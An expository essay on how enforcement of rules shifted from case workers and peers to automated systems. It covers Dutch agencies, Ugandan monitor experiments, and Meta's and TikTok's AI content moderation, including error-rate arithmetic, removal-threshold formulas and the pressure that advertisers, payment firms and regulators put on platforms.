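Officials also added flexibility. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public "street-level bureaucrats". He argued that they effectively make policy, because they decide how to apply rules that can't cover every case.

### When designers replace case workers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two Dutch agencies lost most of this discretion. In the early days, the officials who awarded student grants knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided the student could pay for university too.

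Officials began using computers in the 1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. By the early 1980s, the computers were proposing decisions, and officials mostly pressed a button to accept them. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, a person looked at a student's application only if the student objected to the computer's decision. In the final stage, the system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data and staff mainly design and maintain the software.

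Dutch speeding fines changed in a similar way.

| Step | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Legislators | Legislators, with designers turning the law into software |
| Detecting a breach | A police patrol | A camera |
| Judging it | The officer, then perhaps a prosecutor and a judge | Software, with a prosecutor if the driver appeals |
| Imposing a sanction | A reprimand, or a fine that could vary | A fixed fine by post |
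| Revising the rule | Legislators, while officials could soften it in practice | Legislators and designers |

Before 1990, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a driver proved that a road sign had been missing. The new system didn't allow that. At first, the agency that collected the fines didn't print its telephone number on the notices.

Automation also had advantages. For example, a computer can't be influenced by seeing that a student has a car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in similar agencies showing that decisions complied with the law much better when software supported every part of them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials trusted it too much. *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles, suggests that such systems can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

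Discretion moved to the designers, who had to decide what vague legal terms meant before they could program them. In the student grant system, designers built in one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which a court later rejected. A designer's mistake affects every student in the same position, rather than one at a time as a case worker's does. Bovens and Zouridis recommend that parliament review how agencies turn laws into software, that agencies publish their decision rules, and that citizens be able to ask a person to consider unusual circumstances. They also note that nobody explicitly debated whether the transformation was desirable.

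Courts and parliaments can be slow to correct such systems. For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It chose whom to investigate using an algorithm that counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Harsh rules and officials' decisions also caused much of the harm. Until 2019, the highest administrative court upheld demands that families repay everything. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

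### Elected and randomly chosen punishers

People may obey an official more readily if they helped choose that official. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman published an experiment on this in 2011. They recruited 1,543 members of 50 Ugandan farmers' associations and put them in groups of about ten. *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (Grossman, 2011) gives the details.

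1. In each of six rounds, every player received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and secretly chose how many to put into a shared pot.
2. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally among the players.
3. In two of the three versions, one player became a monitor after the second round. A lottery chose the monitor in one version and a secret ballot in the other.
4. The monitor no longer contributed or received a share, but could spend one coin to take three from any player.

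Players with a randomly chosen monitor contributed 15.0% more than players with no monitor, and those with an elected monitor contributed 25.4% more. The fine alone can't explain high contributions. A player who put in all ten coins got only about two of them back, so a selfish player would rather keep all ten and lose three to the fine.

Some of the advantage of elections appeared before any monitor had punished anyone. In the first round with a monitor, players contributed 8.8% more if they had elected the monitor than if a lottery had picked one. Players also raised their next contribution by almost one coin after a fine from an elected monitor, compared with 0.57 coins after a fine from a monitor picked by lottery. Grossman attributes this to legitimacy, meaning that players felt more obliged to obey someone they had elected. Both kinds of monitor fined about the same number of players,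 though elected monitors came to expect somewhat larger contributions. Elected monitors had themselves contributed less, averaging 3.5 coins in the round before the election, compared with 5.0 for monitors picked by lottery.

The players couldn't punish each other, so the experiment can't show whether an elected official does better than neighbours. Other research is mixed. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which peer punishment was more effective than punishment by a central authority, but notes that elected authorities can do better than peers. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* reports that giving one person all the power to punish protected cooperative players from unfair punishment but didn't increase cooperation. In an experiment in *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), people could voluntarily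 hand their power to punish to someone else. Groups with this option sustained cooperation, while ordinary peer punishment failed to do so.

Leaders can also have legitimacy without being elected. *Elections and Collective Action* points out that unelected traditional leaders in many developing countries organise communal work by appealing to custom. The effect of punishment also depends on what punishers gain from it. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia in which leaders' punishments increased cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from the punishments.

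### Who answers for the enforcer

This history weakens the claim that norms stay tied to human interests only if ordinary people do the punishing. In England, officials took over most formal punishment, yet juries still helped end laws that many people found too harsh. Informal sanctions also survived, as they did among the ranchers of Shasta County, California. Officials gave unpopular people some protection that hostile neighbours would have denied them, though the Dutch benefits scandal shows that officials can mistreat such people too.

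The officials who took over enforcement from neighbours worked for governments that voters could remove, and courts could overturn their decisions. A private platform can write a rule, detect breaches, punish users and hear their appeals without a jury or an election. Courts and legislators can intervene, and users can leave, but leaving is a weak threat if everyone they know is on the same platform.

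The company's income can also depend on which posts and users it removes, whereas the Ugandan monitors' pay didn't depend on how much other players contributed. In this respect the company is closer to the Liberian leaders who profited from punishing, so its users have more reason to doubt that its penalties are for their benefit.

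## How automated moderation detects and punishes

On a large social media platform, software can detect a breach, judge it and impose a sanction before other users see the post. Employees still write and revise the rules. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), published under EU law, describes the main tools.

### Following one comment

Suppose someone writes "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" under a friend's post about a television series. The platform forbids threats of violence. Platforms differ in which checks they use and in what order, but the comment might go through these steps (the scores are invented):

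1. Software computes a short code, a kind of fingerprint, and compares it with the fingerprints of material the company has already banned. Exact and near-exact copies usually come down at once. This comment matches nothing.
2. A classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort posts into categories, estimates how likely the comment is to be a threat. The words "kill you" give it a score of 0.80.
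3. A large language model receives the comment, the company's written rule and perhaps the rest of the conversation. It may recognise the joke and lower the score to 0.30, or miss it and raise the score to 0.97.
4. The company has set a threshold of 0.95, above which software acts alone. Comments scoring between 0.60 and 0.95 go to a human reviewer.
5. Above the threshold, software removes the comment or shows it to fewer people, which Meta calls demotion. A removal may also put a strike on the user's account, and repeated strikes can lead to restrictions or a ban.
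6. The user can appeal. Appeals matter, since platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Users can also start the process by reporting a post. Software then helps decide which posts reviewers see first, based on how severe the suspected violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that language models also take posts out of the reviewers' queue when they find no violation.

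Companies can also reduce their use of automation. In January 2025 Meta began relying more on users to report less severe violations, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Social Media Today reports that Meta's own detection of bullying then fell by 20%. Users therefore regained some of the role of detecting breaches, though Meta still decided what to do about them.

Human reports are often wrong too, at least by Meta's standards. In the first half of 2025, people in the EU sent Facebook about 654,000 formal notices of illegal content. Human reviewers handled all but the duplicates, and Meta removed or blocked content in response to about 19%. Some of the rest may have been offensive without breaking the law or the platform's rules.

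Matching software can also spread one person's mistake. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, by the Oversight Board, draws on cases about Meta's automated enforcement that the board, a panel of outside experts, has reviewed. In a case the board decided in 2022, someone at Meta had wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to the bank of banned images, and the matching software then removed copies that other people posted. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the board took up the case.

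### Why a small error rate means many mistakes

Most posts break no rule, so even a filter that rarely flags an allowed post by mistake can remove more allowed posts than prohibited ones. In the following illustration, users publish 1 billion posts, and 1 million of them (0.1%) break a rule. The company can choose between two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 90% | 60% |
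| False-alarm rate (innocent posts removed) | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Number of violations removed | 0.9 million | 0.6 million |
| Number of innocent posts removed | About 5 million | About 0.1 million |
| Removals that are correct | 15% | 86% |

The last row is the filter's precision:

precision = (v × t) / [v × t + (1 − v) × f]

Here *v* is the share of posts that break the rule, *t* is the share of those posts the filter catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The lower threshold has poor precision because its 0.5% false-alarm rate applies to 999 million innocent posts. The stricter threshold wrongly flags almost none of them but leaves 400,000 violations online instead of 100,000. The company's choice between them depends partly on its interests.

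A company can also use both thresholds, removing posts above the stricter one and sending those between the two to reviewers. In this example, reviewers would get about 5.2 million posts, of which only 300,000 break the rule. One person checking 500 posts a day would need more than 10,000 days to get through them. A language model that could do this second check cheaply would save a lot of money.

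The illustration's 0.1% is realistic. In the second quarter of 2026, adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of content views on Facebook, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also estimates that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of that quarter. Those rates are much closer to the illustration's result for the stricter threshold than for the lower one, though they cover decisions by both software and people.

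At a precision of 91%, about one removal in eleven is a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted that quarter. That could mean up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion items.

Precision also leaves out the violations a platform misses. A company can improve precision by acting only on the most obvious cases, and Social Media Today points out that Meta's mistakes fell partly because it was removing much less content.

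### How much software decides alone

According to Meta, software made 81% of Facebook's removals of non-advertising content in the EU in the first half of 2025. The share varied greatly with the kind of rule.

| Kind of violation | Items removed | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
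| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All removals, including other kinds | 23.8 million | 81% |

Without spam, the automated share drops to 66%. Software enforced the rules on bullying and threats least, and these rules most resemble the norms that people enforce face to face. Whether a remark is bullying can depend on who said it to whom. Older classifiers were poor at such distinctions, so language models matter more for these rules than for spam.

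TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and software made 94.1% of those removals without human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in an earlier period were correct. If that rate still held, software would have wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in those six months. The number of human moderators covering the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

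The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects the individual moderation decisions that platforms must report under the EU's Digital Services Act. In early September 2026 it held 3.8 billion decisions from the previous six months, 43% of them fully automated. But Maynard found in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that most entries come from Google Shopping, which delists hundreds of millions of products a month, so the 43% is little help in understanding how platforms police conversation. Platforms also supply the data themselves, and nobody audits it.

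The database has separate entries for automated detection and automated decisions. If software finds a post and a person decides to remove it, only the detection is automated. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, uses both entries.

### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move much of its enforcement to more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 login theft attempts a day that no review team had caught.

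Under this plan, people still write the policies, train the models and make the final decision on appeals over lost accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and lets a system make real decisions only after it has consistently done better than existing methods.

By June, language models had taken over about half of human review requests at Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026) gives the same two percentages in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, but they refer to review tasks, not staff as the headline says. In *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*,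 heise online expects contractors to lose work first, as Meta lets their contracts expire.

Meta's main evidence for its shift to AI moderation is a set of tests in which language models made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. But in November, employees told the Guardian that the transition was a mess, with systems that missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed legitimate posts. Some teams had shrunk to half their former size, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

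Both accounts could be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human reviewers have a 10% error rate in every language, while the models have an 8% error rate in the languages that account for 90% of posts and 15% in the rest. The models' average error rate is 8.7%, 13% lower than the human rate, yet speakers of the other languages face 50% more mistakes than under human review. Employees who deal with complaints would also see mostly failures.

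*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites the outside group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The counts alone don't explain the rise, which could reflect more mistakes, more accounts that broke the rules, or more people who knew where to report a takedown. Meta denies any political bias.

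The humans in this comparison are paid reviewers, not other users. Replacing them with software removes their discretion, as computers did to low-ranking officials in the Dutch student grant agency, but it doesn't directly take away anyone's ability to object to a friend's remark. Reviewing was also often a bad job. Meta outsourced some of it to poorly paid workers in Kenya, and New America's *Meta's Missteps* describes a lawsuit accusing a subcontractor of luring people there without telling them they would be moderating graphic material. Software can spare people from looking at such material all day.

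Not everyone got a human reviewer before language models arrived, either. In March 2020, when the pandemic left Facebook short of moderators, the company warned that nobody would look at some of the posts users reported. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that this was still happening.

### Where the models learn what breaks a rule

Meta's language models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder. Each training example pairs a post with a reviewer's verdict, and training adjusts the model until its answers usually match the verdicts. Testers then check it on posts it hasn't seen. A model can therefore learn both the written policy and the reviewers' habits, including any bias against a dialect they didn't understand.

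These verdicts can change even when the policy doesn't. In late 2025, nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples used to measure violations.

If people make few new moderation decisions, later models may have to be trained on the decisions of earlier ones. Suppose a word was an insult in eight of every ten posts when reviewers last labelled it, so the model learned to remove it every time. Members of the insulted group then start using the word proudly, and only two posts in ten are insults. The old model still removes all ten. If a new model is trained on those removals, all ten posts are labelled as violations, which is even further from current usage than the reviewers' labels were.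 The new model also learns to allow the kinds of posts that the old model wrongly left up.

This threatens responsiveness. Reviewers live among other people and notice when a word's meaning changes, even if nobody has rewritten the policy. A model may also detect the change if its developers keep training it on recent text, but that training doesn't teach it how people now want the rule to apply.

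Language models also have an advantage when a rule changes, because a company can give them the new wording straight away, whereas it may need thousands of new examples to retrain an ordinary classifier. People can catch mistakes without judging every post. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates its accuracy by having people label samples of removed content, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements.

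Checking overall accuracy this way takes few labels. If about 10% of removals are wrong, roughly 3,500 labels are enough to estimate that figure to within one percentage point. But checking 20 rules separately in each of 100 languages would take about 7 million labels. A company that cuts its reviewers to a small team could still know its average error rate but know little about how accurately it enforces a particular rule in Amharic or Sinhala. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure how common violations are. If those models make the same errors as the models that remove violations, the measurements won't reveal those errors.

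### Errors across languages

Small languages have long had worse moderation because companies had fewer reviewers for them and fewer labelled posts to train classifiers on. The consultancy BSR, which Meta commissioned to review its handling of posts during the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, found that Meta removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and some Arabic posts went to reviewers who didn't know the dialect.

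An average error rate for Arabic would have hidden some of this, because Arabic speakers in different countries can use the same word differently. Software can also miss context that is obvious to anyone who reads the language. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms for nudity, though the picture included the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese.

Meta reports that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. The systems could help people whose language previously had no reviewers. But a system can cover a language and still make many mistakes in it, as Meta's employees complained. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that weaker moderation poses the greatest risk to people already facing political instability and exclusion, because online abuse there has sometimes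 led to violence.

### Whether removal changes what people do next

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) studied 412 million Facebook comments. They compared comments that scored just above a threshold for automatic action with comments that scored just below it, which should be nearly alike apart from what the software did to them. Simply comparing people whose comments were deleted with other users would be misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways.

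Some comments below the threshold still came down for other reasons, and some above it stayed up. The researchers allowed for this with a method called a fuzzy regression discontinuity:

effect of deletion = jump in later rule-breaking at the threshold / jump in the probability of deletion

For example, suppose the probability of deletion rises from 20% to 70% at the threshold, while later violations fall from 10 to 9 per 100 users. Deletion then prevents 1 / 0.5 = 2 violations per 100 users.

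Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, even among other participants. People whose comments were deleted also broke the rules less often afterwards. They commented less too, but that drop was shorter-lived, which suggests that deletion discouraged them from breaking rules more than from commenting. Hiding a comment instead had only small effects that could have been due to chance.

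So software can change behaviour without a person expressing disapproval, though users didn't necessarily adopt a norm. Other people in a thread may have behaved better because there was no longer an insult to answer, and the deleted comment's author may have feared another penalty. The study applies only to borderline comments, and it didn't compare deletion with a rebuke from another user.

The study measured rule-breaking by counting later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. Someone who kept insulting people in words the software didn't recognise would therefore appear to have reformed.

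### Words that get past the filter

TikTok users have invented code words, such as "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex", and often use them without knowing whether the ordinary word would get their video removed. Some want to break a rule without being caught. Others are discussing a bereavement or sex education, which the rule may allow, but don't trust the filter to tell the difference.

In *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that encouraged eating disorders. After Instagram blocked searches for some of their hashtags and put warnings on others, users kept posting under misspellings like the one in the paper's title, which grew more elaborate over time. Posts with the altered tags drew 15% to 30% more participation and support, and included more content about self-harm. The restrictions may not have caused these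 differences, because the most committed members were probably the most willing to learn new spellings.

Meta claims that its new systems can adapt to fast-changing code words, slang and emoji meanings. Such a system would be better at finding drug dealers and could also avoid punishing the bereaved user. But it would be equally good at finding coded criticism of a rule, which users could previously share because the old filter couldn't detect it.

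## Who shapes the rules that platforms enforce

The company that owns a filter decides how likely a violation must be before the filter removes a post. If the company cared only about its own costs, it could easily calculate the best threshold.

### The cheaper mistake

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability *p* that a post breaks a rule, and its estimates are right on average. C_wrong is what the company loses by removing an allowed post, perhaps because an annoyed user leaves. C_miss is what it loses by leaving a violation up, perhaps because an advertiser leaves. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Removal is therefore cheaper when:

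p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

| Cost of a miss compared with a wrongful removal | Remove the post when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| One nineteenth | 0.95 |
| The same | 0.5 |
| 9 times as much | 0.1 |
| 99 times as much | 0.01 |

If a company considers leaving up a post that breaks the rule nine times as bad as removing one that doesn't, it removes a post that has an 11% chance of breaking the rule, even though the post is probably fine.

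Harm to users affects a platform's removal decisions only when someone makes the company bear the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed scam takes $1,000 from a victim but costs the platform only $10 in goodwill, while a wrongful removal costs it $90. The platform minimizes its own expected cost by removing a post only when the probability that it is a scam exceeds 0.9. If the platform had to repay victims, that threshold would fall to about 0.08.

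Ordinary enforcers also consider their own interests, as Milgram's queuers did when they kept quiet to avoid losing their place. But they seldom make money from the person pushing in, whereas a platform can profit from a violation. If that profit exceeds the other costs of leaving the violation up, C_miss is negative, and a company that only minimised costs would leave it up however certain it was that the rule had been broken.

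### Meta's threshold for scam advertisers

Companies rarely publish their thresholds, but Reuters obtained internal documents about fraudulent advertising on Meta's platforms. According to the articles in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. By the formula, that threshold makes sense for a company that loses 19 times as much from a wrongful ban as from a missed fraudster. Reuters doesn't report that Meta made this calculation. Some caution is reasonable because a ban can ruin an honest business.

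But revenue clearly did affect enforcement. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from ads with clear signs of fraud, according to a late 2024 document. In early 2025, Meta barred the team vetting advertisers from taking actions that could cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Likely scammers below the 95% threshold had to pay more to win ad auctions. Meta said this made them less competitive, and that scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly in tests.

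Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but the scam ads with the highest legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months. According to one document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Meta's spokesman denied that this was company policy, said the 0.15% figure wasn't a hard limit, and called the documents a selective view.

In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. When a hacker took over a Canadian air force recruiter's account to promote a cryptocurrency scam, she and her friends reported it more than 100 times, by her estimate. At least five people who knew her through work lost money before Meta took the account down. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a report always leads to a penalty, but on a platform the company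 can ignore the report.

### Advertisers

Advertisers can penalize a platform for missing harmful content by spending their money elsewhere. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to develop common standards for keeping ads away from such content. Common standards can make tolerating that content expensive for a platform, because many advertisers may object to the same things.

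Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, later renamed it X, and relaxed its moderation. The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors* puts X's advertising revenue at about $4.5 billion in 2022, $2.2 billion in 2023 and $2.9 billion in 2025. Musk wasn't willing to restore the old rules to win the money back, so some owners will give up revenue for the rules they prefer.

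X instead sued the federation and several advertisers in August 2024, accusing them of an illegal boycott. Two days later, GARM announced that it was closing because it couldn't afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, ruling that X had failed to show any harm under antitrust law (Reuters, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*). X and the federation settled in July, and the federation said it would not revive GARM or create anything similar (Sriram, 2026, *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*).

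In April 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding with their main competitors on a "Brand Safety Floor". The agencies buy advertising space for other companies, and websites that fell below the floor, including those accused of misinformation, risked losing advertising revenue. Proskauer's *FTC Focus* quotes a statement in the complaint that on brand safety "media agencies have to put competition aside". After a later settlement with Havas, all six of the largest agencies were under orders against such collusion, according to the FTC. Because the agencies settled, no trial tested the accusations.

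These orders make it harder for agencies to jointly pressure a platform, but each advertiser can still leave. The order for Omnicom, which the FTC (2025) approved the previous September, lets Omnicom avoid publishers because of their politics if an individual client tells it to. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, objects that the FTC is itself interfering with speech. MediaPost's *FTC* quotes NewsGuard's reason for suing the FTC, which it accuses of pressuring Omnicom into the order.

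### Payment firms

On 11 July 2025 the campaign group Collective Shout published a letter urging PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and other firms to stop processing payments for platforms that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Four days later Steam, the dominant online shop for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content", according to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*.

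Steam's owner, Valve, told Kotaku (2025) that Mastercard had never contacted it directly. The pressure came through payment processors, which rejected Steam's policy of trying to distribute any legal game. GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) reports that the processors cited a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand. A rule that neither a legislature nor Steam had written therefore determined which legal games people could buy there.

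The smaller shop itch.io hid all of its adult games from search. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io explains that losing PayPal or Stripe would hurt every creator on the site and that a company of its size had "limited ability to 'push back'". Itch.io also let anyone add product pages, and it had over two million of them with unreliable tags. Steam approves every page in advance, so it could remove specific games.

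The formula helps explain the difference. If a shop could lose its payment partner over one prohibited game but loses little by hiding a game, the threshold is close to zero. A shop that can't tell which games are prohibited then does best to hide them all. Software that was better at identifying prohibited games could have spared many creators from having their work hidden. In 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, a game design teacher at New York University complains that itch.io also hid games with difficult themes but no sexual content.

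By 1 August, itch.io was relisting free adult games but not yet paid ones (GamingOnLinux, *itch.io to reindex free adult content*, 2025). Downloading a free game doesn't require a payment processor, so the partial reversal is weak evidence that user protests worked.

### Fines and deadlines

Legislators can make a company pay for harm it would otherwise ignore. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the finding stands, the fine could reach 6% of worldwide turnover, or roughly $9.9 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue. That is more than the $7 billion a year that Meta internally estimated it earns from the most suspicious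 ads.

Actual fines have been far smaller. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, partly by selling misleading blue checkmarks (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In May 2026, it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for inadequately assessing the risk of illegal products (Loyens & Loeff, *The Commission takes the lead*). Neither fine was for leaving up a particular post. The Commission is also challenging addictive features such as infinite scroll (Sarah K 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*), which formulas for removing posts don't cover.

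The DSA can raise C_wrong as well as C_miss. In November 2026, Meta avoided a fine by promising to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The EU's technology chief said people would no longer need up to 20 clicks to do so, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026).

The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It also comes close to setting a threshold itself, because a platform must treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is, a lower standard than a criminal court uses. In October 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, and 4chan refused to pay. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating X over sexualised images of real people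 that users had made with its chatbot, Grok.

American law changed the balance most sharply for intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request from the person it shows, and requires reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC (2026) began enforcing these rules in May, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Platforms are not liable for removing a lawful image in good faith.

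Suppose a wrongful removal costs a platform $50, and it expects the FTC to penalise one miss in a hundred. The expected cost of a miss, C_miss, is then about $531, and the platform should remove any image with more than about a 9% chance of being illegal. If the FTC penalised every miss, the threshold would be about 0.1%. The law firm Latham & Watkins also expects the Act to encourage fairly aggressive removal. Some people will lose lawful pictures as a result, but victims no longer have to hope, as the Canadian recruiter did, that the company will read their report.

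### Pressure without a law

Officials can also pressure a company without passing a law, which American lawyers call jawboning. The US Supreme Court considered the practice twice in 2024. In *NRA v. Vullo*, it ruled unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and several social media users complained that the Biden administration had pushed platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The court ruled that they hadn't shown a close enough link between the pressure and the harm they claimed, so it didn't decide whether the pressure was lawful. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, also decided that year, most of the justices agreed that the Constitution protects a platform's choices about which posts to show. This limits how far states can dictate those choices.

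The next dispute concerned apps and groups that tracked immigration officers. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that officials had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had done so. ICEBlock's developer quotes her in an *Amended Complaint* (2026) against the government. Facebook also disabled a group for sharing sightings in the Chicago area. According to a court order quoted by Law & Crime, moderators had found only five posts and comments to remove, out of thousands of posts and tens of thousands of comments. Facebook's policies didn't call for disabling a group over so few. In April 2026 the judge found that the government had probably coerced Facebook over the group and Apple over a similar app, according to Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms* (2026).

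This kind of pressure works differently from a fine for missed violations. If leaving something up angers the government whether or not it breaks a rule, the company faces an extra cost *G*. It then removes the material when:

p > (C_wrong − G) / (C_wrong + C_miss)

Once *G* is larger than C_wrong, the company removes the material even if it is certain that no rule forbids it, so a more accurate classifier would not change the decision.

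Meta's rule changes of January 2025 are harder to explain. Two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and drop restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. It also said it would set a much higher confidence threshold for its software to remove a post. The new rules allowed users to call people mentally ill for being gay or transgender.

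Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that its filters had been removing too much and that the recent elections felt like a cultural tipping point towards free speech. He had also complained months earlier about pressure from the Biden administration. Trump, who had threatened to jail Zuckerberg, said Meta was "probably" responding to his threats. Fear of the new government, a change in public opinion and Zuckerberg's own views could all have contributed, but public evidence can't show how much each did. The case shows that a company can change a rule within days when its leaders want to. It offers little evidence about whether companies respond to users, since Meta never asked them to vote on the change, and the looser rules on insults also applied in countries that took no part in the American election.

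### Whether voters, customers and competitors protect users

Elected bodies wrote the laws that now raise these costs. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, which is much better evidence of public support than a campaign group's letter to Mastercard. But legislators usually set the penalty and let the company choose the enforcement threshold, which can vary by country. In October 2024 Meta's executives proposed concentrating on scams in countries where they feared regulators would act soon. A vote for stricter rules could therefore protect people in one country and leave those in another exposed. Governments also dispute each other's laws. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States is backing X's attempt to overturn its EU fine. The officials who demanded the removal of ICEBlock worked for an elected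 president, but no law required the removal.

Advertisers have reason to care what their customers think, and many people presumably don't want to see a familiar brand beside racist abuse. But advertisers protect users only where their interests coincide. In 2022 Meta classified scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to focus mainly on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. Someone who lost their savings to a fake investment firm had no ally with comparable influence. Payment firms have even less reason to care what a platform's users think. The players who bought adult games on Steam were card customers too, but giving up their cards would have hurt them much more than it hurt Mastercard.

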